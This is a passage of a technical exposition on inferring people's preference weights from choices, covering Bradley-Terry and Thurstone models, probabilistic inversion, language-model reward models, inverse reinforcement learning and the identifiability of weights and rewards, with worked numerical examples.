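At the best fit the pushes cancel. Let y_i be 1 if the person chose a_i over b_i and 0 otherwise, and let p_i be the predicted probability of that choice. Then

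Σ_i y_i (c(a_i) − c(b_i)) = Σ_i p_i (c(a_i) − c(b_i))

The chosen options' total score on each criterion equals the total the model predicts, except possibly where the criterion's weight has hit the lower limit of zero. Hamilton and colleagues describe the equivalent condition for sports ratings, in which each team has won exactly as many matches as its rating predicts.

Suppose 100 people answer each question about plans A, B and C, with the percentages given earlier. The safety scores of the plans they choose add up to 50 for the first question, 45 + 55 × 0.6 = 78 for the second and 55 × 0.6 = 33 for the third, for a total of 161. The total for cost is also 161. With a first guess of w = 0.6 and β = 2, the predicted totals are about 176 for safety and 146 for cost. The gradient is therefore about −15 for safety and +15 for cost, so the next step lowers the weight on safety.

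If one weight vector explains every answer, the likelihood keeps rising as β grows, so β has no finite estimate.

### One shared weight for plans A, B and C

For the three plans, the model's predictions are

P(A over B) = σ(β(2w − 1)), P(A over C) = σ(β(w − 0.6)), P(B over C) = σ(β(0.4 − w))

Half of the respondents prefer A to B, so w must be 0.5. With that weight, the 45% preference for A over C gives −0.1β = ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.2007, so β ≈ 2.01. The third equation is the same as the second when w = 0.5, so the fit reproduces all three percentages exactly. Thurstone's normal errors also give w = 0.5 and an exact fit, but β is about 1.26 because the normal and logistic curves have different slopes.

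In a Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. The two parameters w and β can match all three survey percentages only because the percentages satisfy this rule (1 × 9/11 = 9/11). If only 40% had preferred B to C, no values of w and β would fit. Probabilistic inversion could still fit the percentages by moving 5% of the population from the leftmost cell to the one beside it.

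The two methods thus draw very different pictures from the same survey:

| | Bradley-Terry, one shared weight | Probabilistic inversion, uniform start |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on safety | 0.5 for everyone | 45% of people below 0.4, 45% above 0.6 |
| Why 45% choose A over C | Everyone values C slightly more but often errs | 45% of people value A more |
| The same person, asked again | May well switch | Gives the same answer |

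We can't tell from the percentages which explanation is right, though we might be able to from each person's full set of answers. The noise in the Bradley-Terry fit is considerable. With β at 2.01, about 12% of the time the shared judge would choose a plan that scores 0 on both criteria over one that scores 1 on both.

Cooke objects to modeling a person's choices as random. A person who prefers Bach to Mozart will choose Bach with probability one, so random choice contradicts the assumption that the person has a utility function. Cooke allows another reading, in which the stakeholder is drawn at random from the population. This makes the formula valid for a single pair, but the analyst must then ignore that the same stakeholder answered many questions.

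### Why the uncertainty shrinks

A Bayesian analyst reports a distribution over w instead of a single best value:

p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × Π_i σ(β w·d_i)

Here p(w) is the analyst's distribution before seeing any answers. With many answers, the result (the posterior) is approximately normal around the best-fitting weight, and its variance is 1 divided by the information in the answers. Each answer adds β² × p(1 − p) × g² to this information, where p is the predicted probability of the choice and g is how fast the difference in value changes with w. For A against B, g is 2, and for the other two questions its size is 1. One respondent's three answers therefore add about 4.03 × (1 + 0.2475 + 0.2475) ≈ 6.0, so after n respondents the standard deviation is about 0.41/√n.

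If the percentages stay the same as the survey grows, the two methods report these standard deviations:

| Respondents | Posterior for the shared w | Spread of w across people, from probabilistic inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.31 |

The posterior describes what the analyst knows about a weight that everyone is assumed to share. More answers make the estimate of that weight more precise, even if people's actual weights differ. If the population consists of two camps, a larger survey only makes the analyst more certain of a weight near 0.5, which hardly anyone holds.

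The analyst learns β much more slowly. Even with 1,000 respondents, its standard deviation is about 0.45, because responses to all three questions are close to 50/50 and provide little evidence about how people choose when the difference is large.

The posterior is also too narrow when the same people answer several questions, because the likelihood treats their answers as independent. In the divided population that probabilistic inversion finds, the true sampling error of the estimated w would be about 1.6 times the figure in the table. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews models that allow for dependence between answers and considers them more realistic.

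### UNIBALANCE: several models, the same comparisons

Cooke's program UNIBALANCE fits paired comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model, two versions of Thurstone's model, and probabilistic inversion. It estimates values for the options, not weights for criteria. Thurstone C assumes equal spreads and independent values, while Thurstone B allows slightly different spreads and a constant correlation between values.

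Probabilistic inversion in *UNIBALANCE* (Cooke, 2008) requires one assumption about people, that everyone agrees on two reference outcomes, one better and one worse than all the options under study. These outcomes set a common scale from 0 to 1. The program then reweights uniform samples of the options' values, as in Neslo's ten-sample example. In the *UNIBALANCE Users Manual*, Macutkiewicz and Cooke (2006) recommend using 16,000 samples and removing respondents whose answers contain so many circular patterns that guessing could explain them.

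In a demonstration with six policies, IPF matched the observed percentages to four decimal places after 100 iterations, while PARFUM needed 5,000. In the fitted population, the values of policies 2 and 6 had a correlation of 0.28, and those of policies 2 and 1 were almost uncorrelated. Thurstone C rules out such a pattern by assumption, and Bradley-Terry estimates a single value per policy without modeling a population.

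Cooke's earlier paper on stakeholder preferences compares the other models more fully, using invented answers from ten stakeholders about six cars. Bradley-Terry strengths are ratios, but their logarithms can be compared with Thurstone's values. The table uses these logarithms and rescales each set of values so that the best car has 1 and the worst has 0.

| Car | Comparisons won, of 50 | Bradley-Terry (log) | Thurstone C | Thurstone B |
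|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 35 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ka | 31 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Astra | 31 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Xsra | 24 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| BMW | 19 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Rolls | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No car's value differs by more than 0.04 between models. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry's estimates depend only on the number of wins, so it gives the Ka and the Astra the same value because they won equally often. Thurstone's models also take into account which cars each car beat. Statistical tests reject neither Bradley-Terry nor Thurstone C. But the agreement between models is weak evidence for any of them, since they all summarise the group by one typical value per car.

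To estimate how much each criterion matters, Cooke regresses the Thurstone C values on price, monthly payments, mileage and room. Six cars are too few to estimate five coefficients well. The coefficient for price is 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so Cooke cannot distinguish it from zero. Putting the weights directly into the likelihood, as in the formula for θ, avoids the separate regression, but it would not separate the effects of price and monthly payments when the two rise together.

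### Reward models

Developers of large language models use the Bradley-Terry likelihood to train reward models, which are neural networks that rate a response to a prompt with a single number. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards responses with high ratings. The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Nobody has scored the responses on safety, accuracy or anything else, so the network has to compute a value from the text itself. Training minimises

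L(φ) = −average of ln σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, and φ stands for all the parameters of the network. This is the earlier log-likelihood with its sign reversed, and r_φ has replaced the weighted sum. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry formulation as the field's default objective for training reward models on pairwise preferences.

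Developers usually start with a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the resulting reward models range from 350 million to about 70 billion parameters. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) states that standard training uses only the output at the end of the response, and that the labels come from human annotators, a prompted language model or both. Small models can be used for narrow tasks. For example, *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) trains its reward models from language models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters.

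Like the additive model, the new layer computes a weighted sum, v·h, where h is a long list of numbers that the network derives from the text and v is a list of coefficients. But training chooses h and v together, whereas the scores of plans A, B and C were fixed in advance. Multiplying h by any invertible matrix, and v by the transpose of that matrix's inverse, leaves every reward unchanged. An entry of v therefore does not measure how much safety or any other named value counts, and neither do the billions of parameters in the layers below.

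Preference labels don't identify which features of an answer led to its being preferred. Zeng and colleagues describe a student who asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests a polite apology with an explanation, and the rejected one suggests saying "you were busy". The preferred answer is more polite, more detailed and more professional, and any of these qualities could explain the preference. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if preferred responses are often polite or detailed, training may raise the reward for these features even where they are irrelevant.

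One remedy in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is to train separate outputs for helpfulness, safety and accuracy. This restores named scores that a developer can combine using explicit weights, but it requires labels that distinguish the criteria.

Even the total reward has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no prediction. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one reference response sets the zero point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons outside its training data, and by the behaviour it leads to, instead of treating its raw output as a utility.

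A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, does not train a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) explains that it uses the same loss but computes the reward from the language model being trained. The reward for a response is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under that model and its probability under a reference model. Both methods normally assume one reward function for the whole population, but a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general reproduce the answers of a population whose members have different rewards.

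## How inverse reinforcement learning infers weights from behaviour

Much of what people do is a series of decisions, each of which changes the options open to them later. Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's weights from a record of such decisions, whereas survey methods use their comparisons of finished plans. For example, a taxi driver crossing a city chooses a road at every junction, and her choices depend on the weights she gives to time, fuel and stress.

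In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace inverse reinforcement learning to early control theory, when Kalman asked whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of its cost function. Economists took up similar questions about utility in the 1970s.

Inverse reinforcement learning differs from the survey methods mainly in its forward map. To predict a route from a weight vector, an analyst has to work out what a person with those weights would plan to do.

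### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such a setting is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- the states an agent can be in, such as a particular stretch of road
- the actions available in each state, such as turning left
- the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action
- a discount factor γ, usually below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now
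- a reward for each state, or for each action in each state

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results. In the basic form of inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst knows everything except the reward and observes either the policy or some trajectories.

Researchers usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of "features", their name for the scores of a state on the criteria. If φ(s) lists the features of state s, the value of a policy π is

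E[Σ_t γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π)

Here μ(π) is the list of expected discounted feature totals under the policy π. This is the additive model again, with a policy instead of an outcome and expected totals instead of scores.

The weights an analyst should infer from a choice depend on when the outcomes arrive. Suppose that plans B and C work at once, but plan A takes five years to build and scores zero on both criteria until then. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per year, A is worth 0.95^5 ≈ 0.774 times what it would be worth without the delay. If a person chooses A over C, 0.774w must exceed 0.6, so her weight on safety, w, is above about 0.78. An analyst who overlooked the delay would conclude only that it is above 0.6. With γ = 0.9, A is worth only 0.59 times its undelayed value, and nobody whose weights sum to one would choose it over C. The analyst therefore needs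 the right discount factor. People who plan badly will also appear to have different weights from the ones they hold.

### The inequalities behind an optimal policy

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published in 2000, starts from an agent whose policy is optimal and describes all the rewards that would make it so. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the result as a set of inequalities, which must hold for every action a:

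(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, and P_π and P_a are tables of transition probabilities for following the policy and for taking action a in every state. V lists the value of each state to an agent who follows the policy from there on, so V = R + γP_πV, which gives V = (I − γP_π)^(−1) R. The condition for the policy to be optimal is therefore P_πV ≥ P_aV for every action a, which means that in every state the policy must lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. The reward of the current state drops out because the agent receives it whatever she does.

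The inequalities are linear in the rewards, so the rewards that satisfy them form a region with flat sides. This region is the sequential counterpart of a response cell. For someone who chooses A when all three plans work at once, the inequalities reduce to w ≥ 0.5 and w ≥ 0.6. Amin and Singh point out that the region always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

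Ng and Russell use a heuristic to choose a reward from the region. They use linear programming to find the reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. For the person who chooses A, this gives w = 1, because A's lead over both other plans grows with w, although w = 0.65 would explain the choice equally well.

The inequalities also don't allow for mistakes. If the same person chooses A 999 times and C once, the only weight that makes every choice optimal is w = 0.6, where she is indifferent between A and C. If she also chooses B once, no weight makes all her choices optimal.

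### Matching the expert's totals

The next approach gives up on recovering the true weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a policy that performs as well as an expert's by the expert's own unknown standard. Because value is w·μ(π), two policies with the same feature totals are equally good under every weight vector. If the totals differ by at most ε in Euclidean distance, the values differ by at most ε for any weight vector of length 1 or less. The algorithm has four steps:

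1. Estimate the expert's feature totals from demonstrations, and start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is at most ε.

At that point, at least one policy on the list does nearly as well as the expert, whatever the expert's true weights are. Abbeel and Ng also show how to combine the policies into a single policy that does nearly as well under all possible weights. The agent picks one of the policies at random at the start, with suitable probabilities, and follows it throughout.

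Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. It came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more. They also built a highway driving simulator in which one car moves faster than all the others and must sometimes leave the road to avoid a crash. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The features recorded the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane, and the learned policy resembled the demonstration for all five styles.

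The weights mostly make sense too, although Abbeel and Ng stress that their theory guarantees nothing about them. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for a considerate driver and +0.234 for one who tried to hit as many cars as possible. For a driver who stayed in the middle lane whatever was in front, the collision weight was 0.009. But that driver's weights were −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right, even though the driver never entered either lane in the demonstration, so there was no evidence about which was worse.

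### Maximum entropy over trajectories

Many different distributions of trajectories can have the same average totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most even distribution that the totals allow. If φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along trajectory τ, and φ̃ is the average of these lists over the observed trajectories, the task is to

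maximise −Σ_τ P(τ) ln P(τ), subject to Σ_τ P(τ) φ(τ) = φ̃ and Σ_τ P(τ) = 1

Let w contain one Lagrange multiplier for each feature. The same steps as for probabilistic inversion then give

P(τ) = e^(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to one. The multipliers have taken the place of weights in a reward function. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. With only two trajectories to choose from, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The multipliers need not sum to one, so w here corresponds to β times the weight vector in that model.

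The distribution with the most entropy also gives the observed trajectories the highest likelihood of any distribution of this form. An analyst can therefore find w by climbing the log-likelihood, whose gradient, per observed trajectory, is

φ̃ − Σ_τ P(τ) φ(τ)

The update to each weight depends on the observed total for that criterion minus the total that the current weights predict. For example, if drivers spent more time on motorways than predicted, the weight on motorways goes up.

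The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so nobody lists them all. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a calculation that works backwards from the final step:

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = ln Σ_a e^(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. Ordinary planning sets V(s) to the largest Q. Here the logarithm of a sum replaces that maximum with a softened one, which leads to a policy that gives every action some probability. Each gradient step requires a new round of this planning, so the method takes far more computing than fitting the Bradley-Terry model to a list of comparisons.

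Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, described by 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. On 7,403 trips held out for testing, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time. The best competing method for inferring weights reached 77.7%, so most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' preferences, and only a little from using maximum entropy.

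The exponential formula is exact only if the result of every action is certain. Otherwise, the original method multiplies the probability of each trajectory by the probabilities of its transitions, which Gleave and Toyer show makes the modelled agent too willing to take risks. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 0 for sure or a gamble that pays +3 or −3 with equal probability. The gamble gets a weight of (e^3 + e^(−3))/2 ≈ 10.1, against 1 for the safe option, so the model predicts that the agent gambles 91% of the time, even though the average rewards are equal. The corrected version, known as maximum causal entropy, uses the backward calculation, which takes the expectation before the exponential and so predicts 50%. The problem doesn't affect Ziebart and colleagues' model of Pittsburgh's roads, because they treated the result of every turn as certain.

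### Spread between people and spread in behaviour

On a finite list, the distribution with the most entropy also has the least information relative to a uniform starting distribution. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that when chance affects the results of actions, the original model picks the distribution closest to the environment's dynamics among those that match the totals. Probabilistic inversion and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning therefore solve the same kind of optimization problem over different things.

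| | Probabilistic inversion | Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities belong to | weight vectors | trajectories |
| The fit must match | the share of people who give each answer | the average total on each criterion |
| Lagrange multipliers | one for each answer | the weights themselves |
| Result | a distribution over weights | one weight vector |
| Spread can stand for | differences between people | randomness in behaviour |

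The difference matters when an analyst pools the behaviour of many people. Suppose everyone in the population that probabilistic inversion found for plans A, B and C picks one plan from all three. A and B each get 45% of the choices and C gets 10%, so the average score is 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.51 on both criteria. If w is zero, maximum entropy gives each plan a third of the choices and an average score of 0.533. The observed average is lower, so the fitted weights are negative, at about −7.5 for both safety and cost. A and B are then worth −7.5 each, and C is worth −9.0.

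These weights reproduce the three shares exactly, but they describe people who dislike both safety and saving money, when everyone in the population values at least one of them. The model has only one weight vector to explain why so few people choose the compromise, C. If everyone shared the same positive weights, C would be worth more than the average of A and B, so it could not be the least popular plan. If the analyst rules out negative weights, the best fit is zero for both, which means that people choose at random.

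For a single person whose choices vary from day to day, maximum entropy is more reasonable, because there is only one weight vector to find. But the analyst cannot tell from average totals whether they come from one such person or from a population whose members differ. Abbeel and Ng's agent, who draws a policy at random before each trip, has the same totals as a population in which each person always follows their own policy. Ziebart and colleagues describe their result as the taxi drivers' "collective utility function". Their tests show that this function predicts routes well, but not that any of the 25 drivers has those weights.

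Textbooks sometimes blur the distinction. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that the method finds "a distribution over reward functions", but then fits a single parameter vector by maximum likelihood. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an intermediate case, a method that maximises entropy over deterministic policies. An analyst could treat each of those policies as a person who always acts in the same way, and the spread across policies as differences between people.

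Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning returns a distribution over rewards. It works like Bayesian preference learning, but uses the probabilities of a person's actions instead of the probabilities of her answers. In the version Ziebart and colleagues describe, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Suppose someone chooses A from the three plans and β is 10. That choice has probability 0.95 if w = 0.9 and 0.21 if w = 0.5, so it favours 0.9 by about 4.5 to 1. Three such choices favour 0.9 by about 90 to 1. As in preference learning, the spread of the distribution represents the analyst's uncertainty about a single weight vector.

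Ziebart and colleagues object to this model of choice because its probabilities depend on where routes branch. If two of three equally good routes share their first stretch of road, the driver is equally likely to take the shared road or the separate one at the first junction. The separate route therefore gets 50% of the trips, and the other two get 25% each. Under maximum entropy, each route gets a third. Bayesian methods are also hard to scale, because each candidate weight vector requires solving a separate planning problem. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that researchers had applied them only to fairly simple environments.

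### Learning what a value means, then how much it counts

All these methods need the features to be specified in advance. An analyst can measure fuel and travel time but has no direct measure of "professionalism". In their study of individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore learn what each value means before they infer its weight.

In the first step, experts compare pairs of trajectories on one value at a time. Neural networks then learn a reward for each value, using the same loss that trains reward models for language models. But the labels are degrees instead of yes-or-no answers. A label of 0.88 means that the first trajectory is ahead by 2 units, because σ(2) ≈ 0.88. The sizes of these differences matter because the second step trades values against one another. An analyst who knew only that one route is more comfortable could not tell how much extra time it would be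 worth. When people cannot give such exact labels, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each trajectory on a scale and calculating the labels from the ratings.

The second step holds these rewards fixed and applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to one agent's behaviour. The only unknowns are the weights on the named values.

The first test simulates a firefighter in a burning high-rise, with 1,200 states and seven actions. The two values are professionalism and proximity, which here means saving as many lives as possible. Containing the fire scores 0.8 on professionalism and 0.2 on proximity. Evacuating people scores 1 on proximity, but its professionalism score falls as the fire grows. At intensity 3, with poor knowledge of the building, that score is 0.4. An agent that considers only the immediate reward should then evacuate people if its weight on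 professionalism is below two-thirds, and otherwise contain the fire. But evacuating without equipment in these conditions also injures the firefighter, and an incapacitated firefighter scores −1 on both values, so an agent that plans ahead may have a different threshold.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated six agents whose weights on professionalism ranged from 0 to 1, and recovered all the weights to within 0.002. The learned values and weights together ranked more than 99% of random pairs of trajectories correctly.

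The second test uses 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). The learned weights led to the same routes as the true ones for all ten simulated drivers, but the weights themselves were sometimes well off:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
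| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors to the correlation between fuel use and travel time. By their figures, a driver on this network who cares only about fuel uses just 2% or so less of it, on average, than one who cares only about time, and takes about 1% longer. By contrast, a driver who cares only about comfort has a discomfort cost 24% below that of the driver who cares only about time, and the learned weights on comfort are never off by more than 0.08. The drivers in the second and fourth rows have practically the same average costs, although one gives fuel a third of the weight and the other gives it none, so their routes provide very little evidence of which weights each driver has.

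Wrong weights can still cause harm even when they produce the correct routes. In the second row, the learned weights rank one in twenty pairs of random routes incorrectly. The driver would never take most of these random routes, but they could become relevant if a road closed or the price of fuel changed.

Correlation is probably not the only reason the firefighters' weights were easier to recover. The simulated firefighters choose actions at random, with probabilities set by the same softened planning rule that the learning algorithm assumes, so how often they take each action shows how much better or worse it is than the others. The drivers always take their best route, which shows only that the other routes are no better. In both tests, the algorithm also had each agent's complete policy instead of a sample of trips, so there was no sampling error. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have not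 yet tried the method on real people's sequences of decisions.

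## What one person's choices can determine

In the Shanghai test, recording more trips would not have improved the estimated weights, because the weights were not identifiable. A weight vector is identifiable if, given unlimited data, it is the only one consistent with the data. The simplest case is a single person whose weights never change and whom the analyst can question or watch for as long as necessary.

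### Choices without errors

If someone who never errs picks A from plans A, B and C, her choice shows only that her weight on safety, w, is above 0.6. Repeating the question doesn't narrow this range, but changing the options does. If the planners improve C to (0.8, 0.8) and she still picks A, w is above 0.8. If she switches to C, w is between 0.6 and 0.8.

A plan that scores (k, k) is worth k to everybody, so her choice between that plan and A shows whether w is above k. The analyst can halve the response cell with each question by setting k at the midpoint of the remaining interval. Ten questions narrow w to an interval of width 1/1,024. More questions can make the cell as small as the analyst likes, but never a single point.

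This works because the analyst assumes a weighted sum. Without such an assumption, even unlimited questions may not reveal a person's preference, as Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) show in *Preference Identification*. Suppose a person always prefers larger numbers, and an experimenter asks her about pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. However many pairs the experimenter tries, some continuous preference agrees with every answer and still ranks 0 above 1. To rule this out, Chambers and colleagues require that the questions eventually cover the whole range of options densely, and that preferences follow an order known in advance, such as "more is better". Non-negative weights give such an order, because a plan that scores higher on every criterion can't be worse. Under these conditions, any preference that fits the answers gets close to the true one as the questions accumulate.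 Utility functions that fit the answers are sure to converge only if they are selected carefully.

### Origin, unit and noise

Choices between outcomes that are certain reveal only how a person ranks them. If a function u explains the choices, so does u³ or any other increasing function of u. The additive model rules out most of these alternatives when the options are varied enough, and so do choices between gambles if the person judges a gamble by its average value. The functions that still fit are αu + c, for any positive number α and any constant c. For example, Amin and Singh note that rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states are the same incentives in different units. They select one version by setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. In the additive model, the scores fix the origin, and requiring the weights to sum to one fixes the unit.

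The unit matters more when people make errors. The Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on θ = βw, where w is the person's weights and β is how closely their choices follow them. A fitted θ of (3, 2) could therefore mean weights of 3 and 2 with β = 1, or weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with β = 5. The ratio between the weights is the same in both cases, so the trade-off between safety and cost can be identified from choices, but how strongly the person cares about them cannot. If Ann's θ is (6, 4) and Ben's is (3, 2), Ben may care half as much as Ann about both criteria, or he may follow his values half as closely. No number of choices can settle which, and this matters if someone wants to add Ann's values to Ben's.

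Some models let the amount of noise differ between options. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that in these models, multiplying every reward and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, so choices alone can't determine the scale. It solves this by adding two judgments about whether a response's value exceeds each of two fixed levels.

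Errors also provide information that perfect choices don't. Take two people with β = 5, one with w = 0.7 and one with w = 0.9. Without errors, they would give the same answers about plans A, B and C. With Bradley-Terry errors, the probabilities are

| | A over B | A over C |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.7 | 88% | 62% |
| w = 0.9 | 98% | 82% |

These frequencies determine both w and β. For the first person, the log-odds are 2.0 and 0.5, so β(2w − 1) = 2 and β(w − 0.6) = 0.5. Dividing the second equation by the first gives (w − 0.6)/(2w − 1) = 0.25, so w = 0.7 and β = 5. As with the simulated firefighters, we can tell how close each decision was from how often the person erred.

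The analyst must know what form the errors take. Getting the shape of the curve slightly wrong does little damage here: with Thurstone's normal errors instead of logistic ones, the same frequencies give w ≈ 0.71. But *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a more serious problem. In its model, the log-odds of choosing i over j are

β_ij (v_i − v_j) + η_ij

where v_i is the value of option i, β_ij is the attention the person pays to that pair, and η_ij is a default that favours one option regardless of value. If the analyst knows neither the attention nor the defaults, every possible set of values fits the data perfectly.

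For example, the first person's 62% for A over C has log-odds of 0.5. Someone with w = 0.5 and β = 5 values C more, which contributes −0.5 to the log-odds of choosing A, but she would choose A just as often if she also had a default of 1.0 towards A, perhaps because it comes first on the page. Swapping the order of the plans would reveal that default, because she would then choose A only 18% of the time, whereas more answers to the same question wouldn't reveal it. If the analyst can rule out defaults but attention still varies freely between pairs, any values that put the options in the right order will fit.

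### Criteria that move together

Suppose planners add wildlife as a third criterion and show someone these plans:

| Plan | Safety | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| F | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Between any two of these plans, the difference in safety scores equals the difference in wildlife scores, while cost scores vary independently. On safety and wildlife together, F leads D by 0.6w_s + 0.6w_l = 0.6(w_s + w_l), where w_s and w_l are the weights on safety and wildlife. The person's choices can therefore show that these two weights add up to, say, 0.7, leaving 0.3 for cost, but not how the 0.7 is divided between safety and wildlife.

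This doesn't affect predictions as long as every plan follows the same pattern. It matters when someone proposes plan G, a concrete wall that scores 0.9 on safety and 0.1 on wildlife and costs the same as E. G's lead over E is 0.4w_s − 0.5w_l. This is +0.19 with weights of 0.6 on safety and 0.1 on wildlife, and −0.26 with those weights swapped. Both sets of weights fit all the earlier answers, so the analyst can't predict which plan the person would choose. Asking her to choose between them would help narrow down the weights. If she prefers G, her weight on safety must be above about 0.39.

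Noisy choices determine every weight in θ only if the score differences between options point in as many independent directions as there are criteria. Criteria seldom move together perfectly, so the weights are usually identifiable in principle, but they are hard to estimate when the criteria are strongly correlated. If the differences on two criteria have a correlation of 0.98, the standard errors of their weights are roughly five times as large as with uncorrelated differences, and the analyst needs about 25 times as many answers to reach the same precision.

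### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

Sequences of decisions add another ambiguity, because an action may be attractive for its own reward or for what it leads to. In 1999, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* identified a large family of changes to the reward that never affect which policy is best. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and define

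R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives the discounted potential of each state she enters and pays back the potential of each state she leaves. Over a whole trajectory, the new total is

Σ γ^t R′_t = Σ γ^t R_t + Σ γ^(t+1) Φ(s_(t+1)) − Σ γ^t Φ(s_t) = Σ γ^t R_t − Φ(s_0)

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only Φ(s_0) is left. The agent's actions don't affect the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. By the same argument, Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so neither the best action nor the softened policy of maximum causal entropy changes.

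The change is called potential-based shaping, and it can make a reward look very strange. Suppose a driver goes from home to work over a bridge or through a tunnel, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Giving the bridge a potential of 10, and every other place a potential of zero, has this effect:

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to bridge | −2 | +7 |
| Bridge to work | −3 | −13 |
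| Home to tunnel | −4 | −4 |
| Tunnel to work | −1 | −1 |
| Total over the bridge, γ = 0.9 | −4.7 | −4.7 |
| Total through the tunnel, γ = 0.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |

The second column seems to describe someone who loves reaching the bridge and hates leaving it. She behaves exactly like the first driver, including how often she makes mistakes.

Adding a constant to every reward is usually harmless for the same reason. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves that this is a special case of shaping, where the potential must be −c/(1 − γ) everywhere to add c at every step. The exception is a task that can end at different times. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the argument then needs an extra condition, and that setting the potential to zero in every final state is enough. A constant potential fails that condition. Suppose the driver can also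 take a direct road to work, with one step and a reward of −4.8. She prefers the bridge at −4.7. If we subtract 1 from the reward for every step, the bridge route falls to −6.6 and the direct road only to −5.8, so she should switch.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that if people judge stretches of behaviour by their total reward, comparisons between equally long stretches can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, because it changes both totals by the same amount. An analyst who learns a reward this way may therefore predict every comparison correctly and still not know whether the person would rather finish early.

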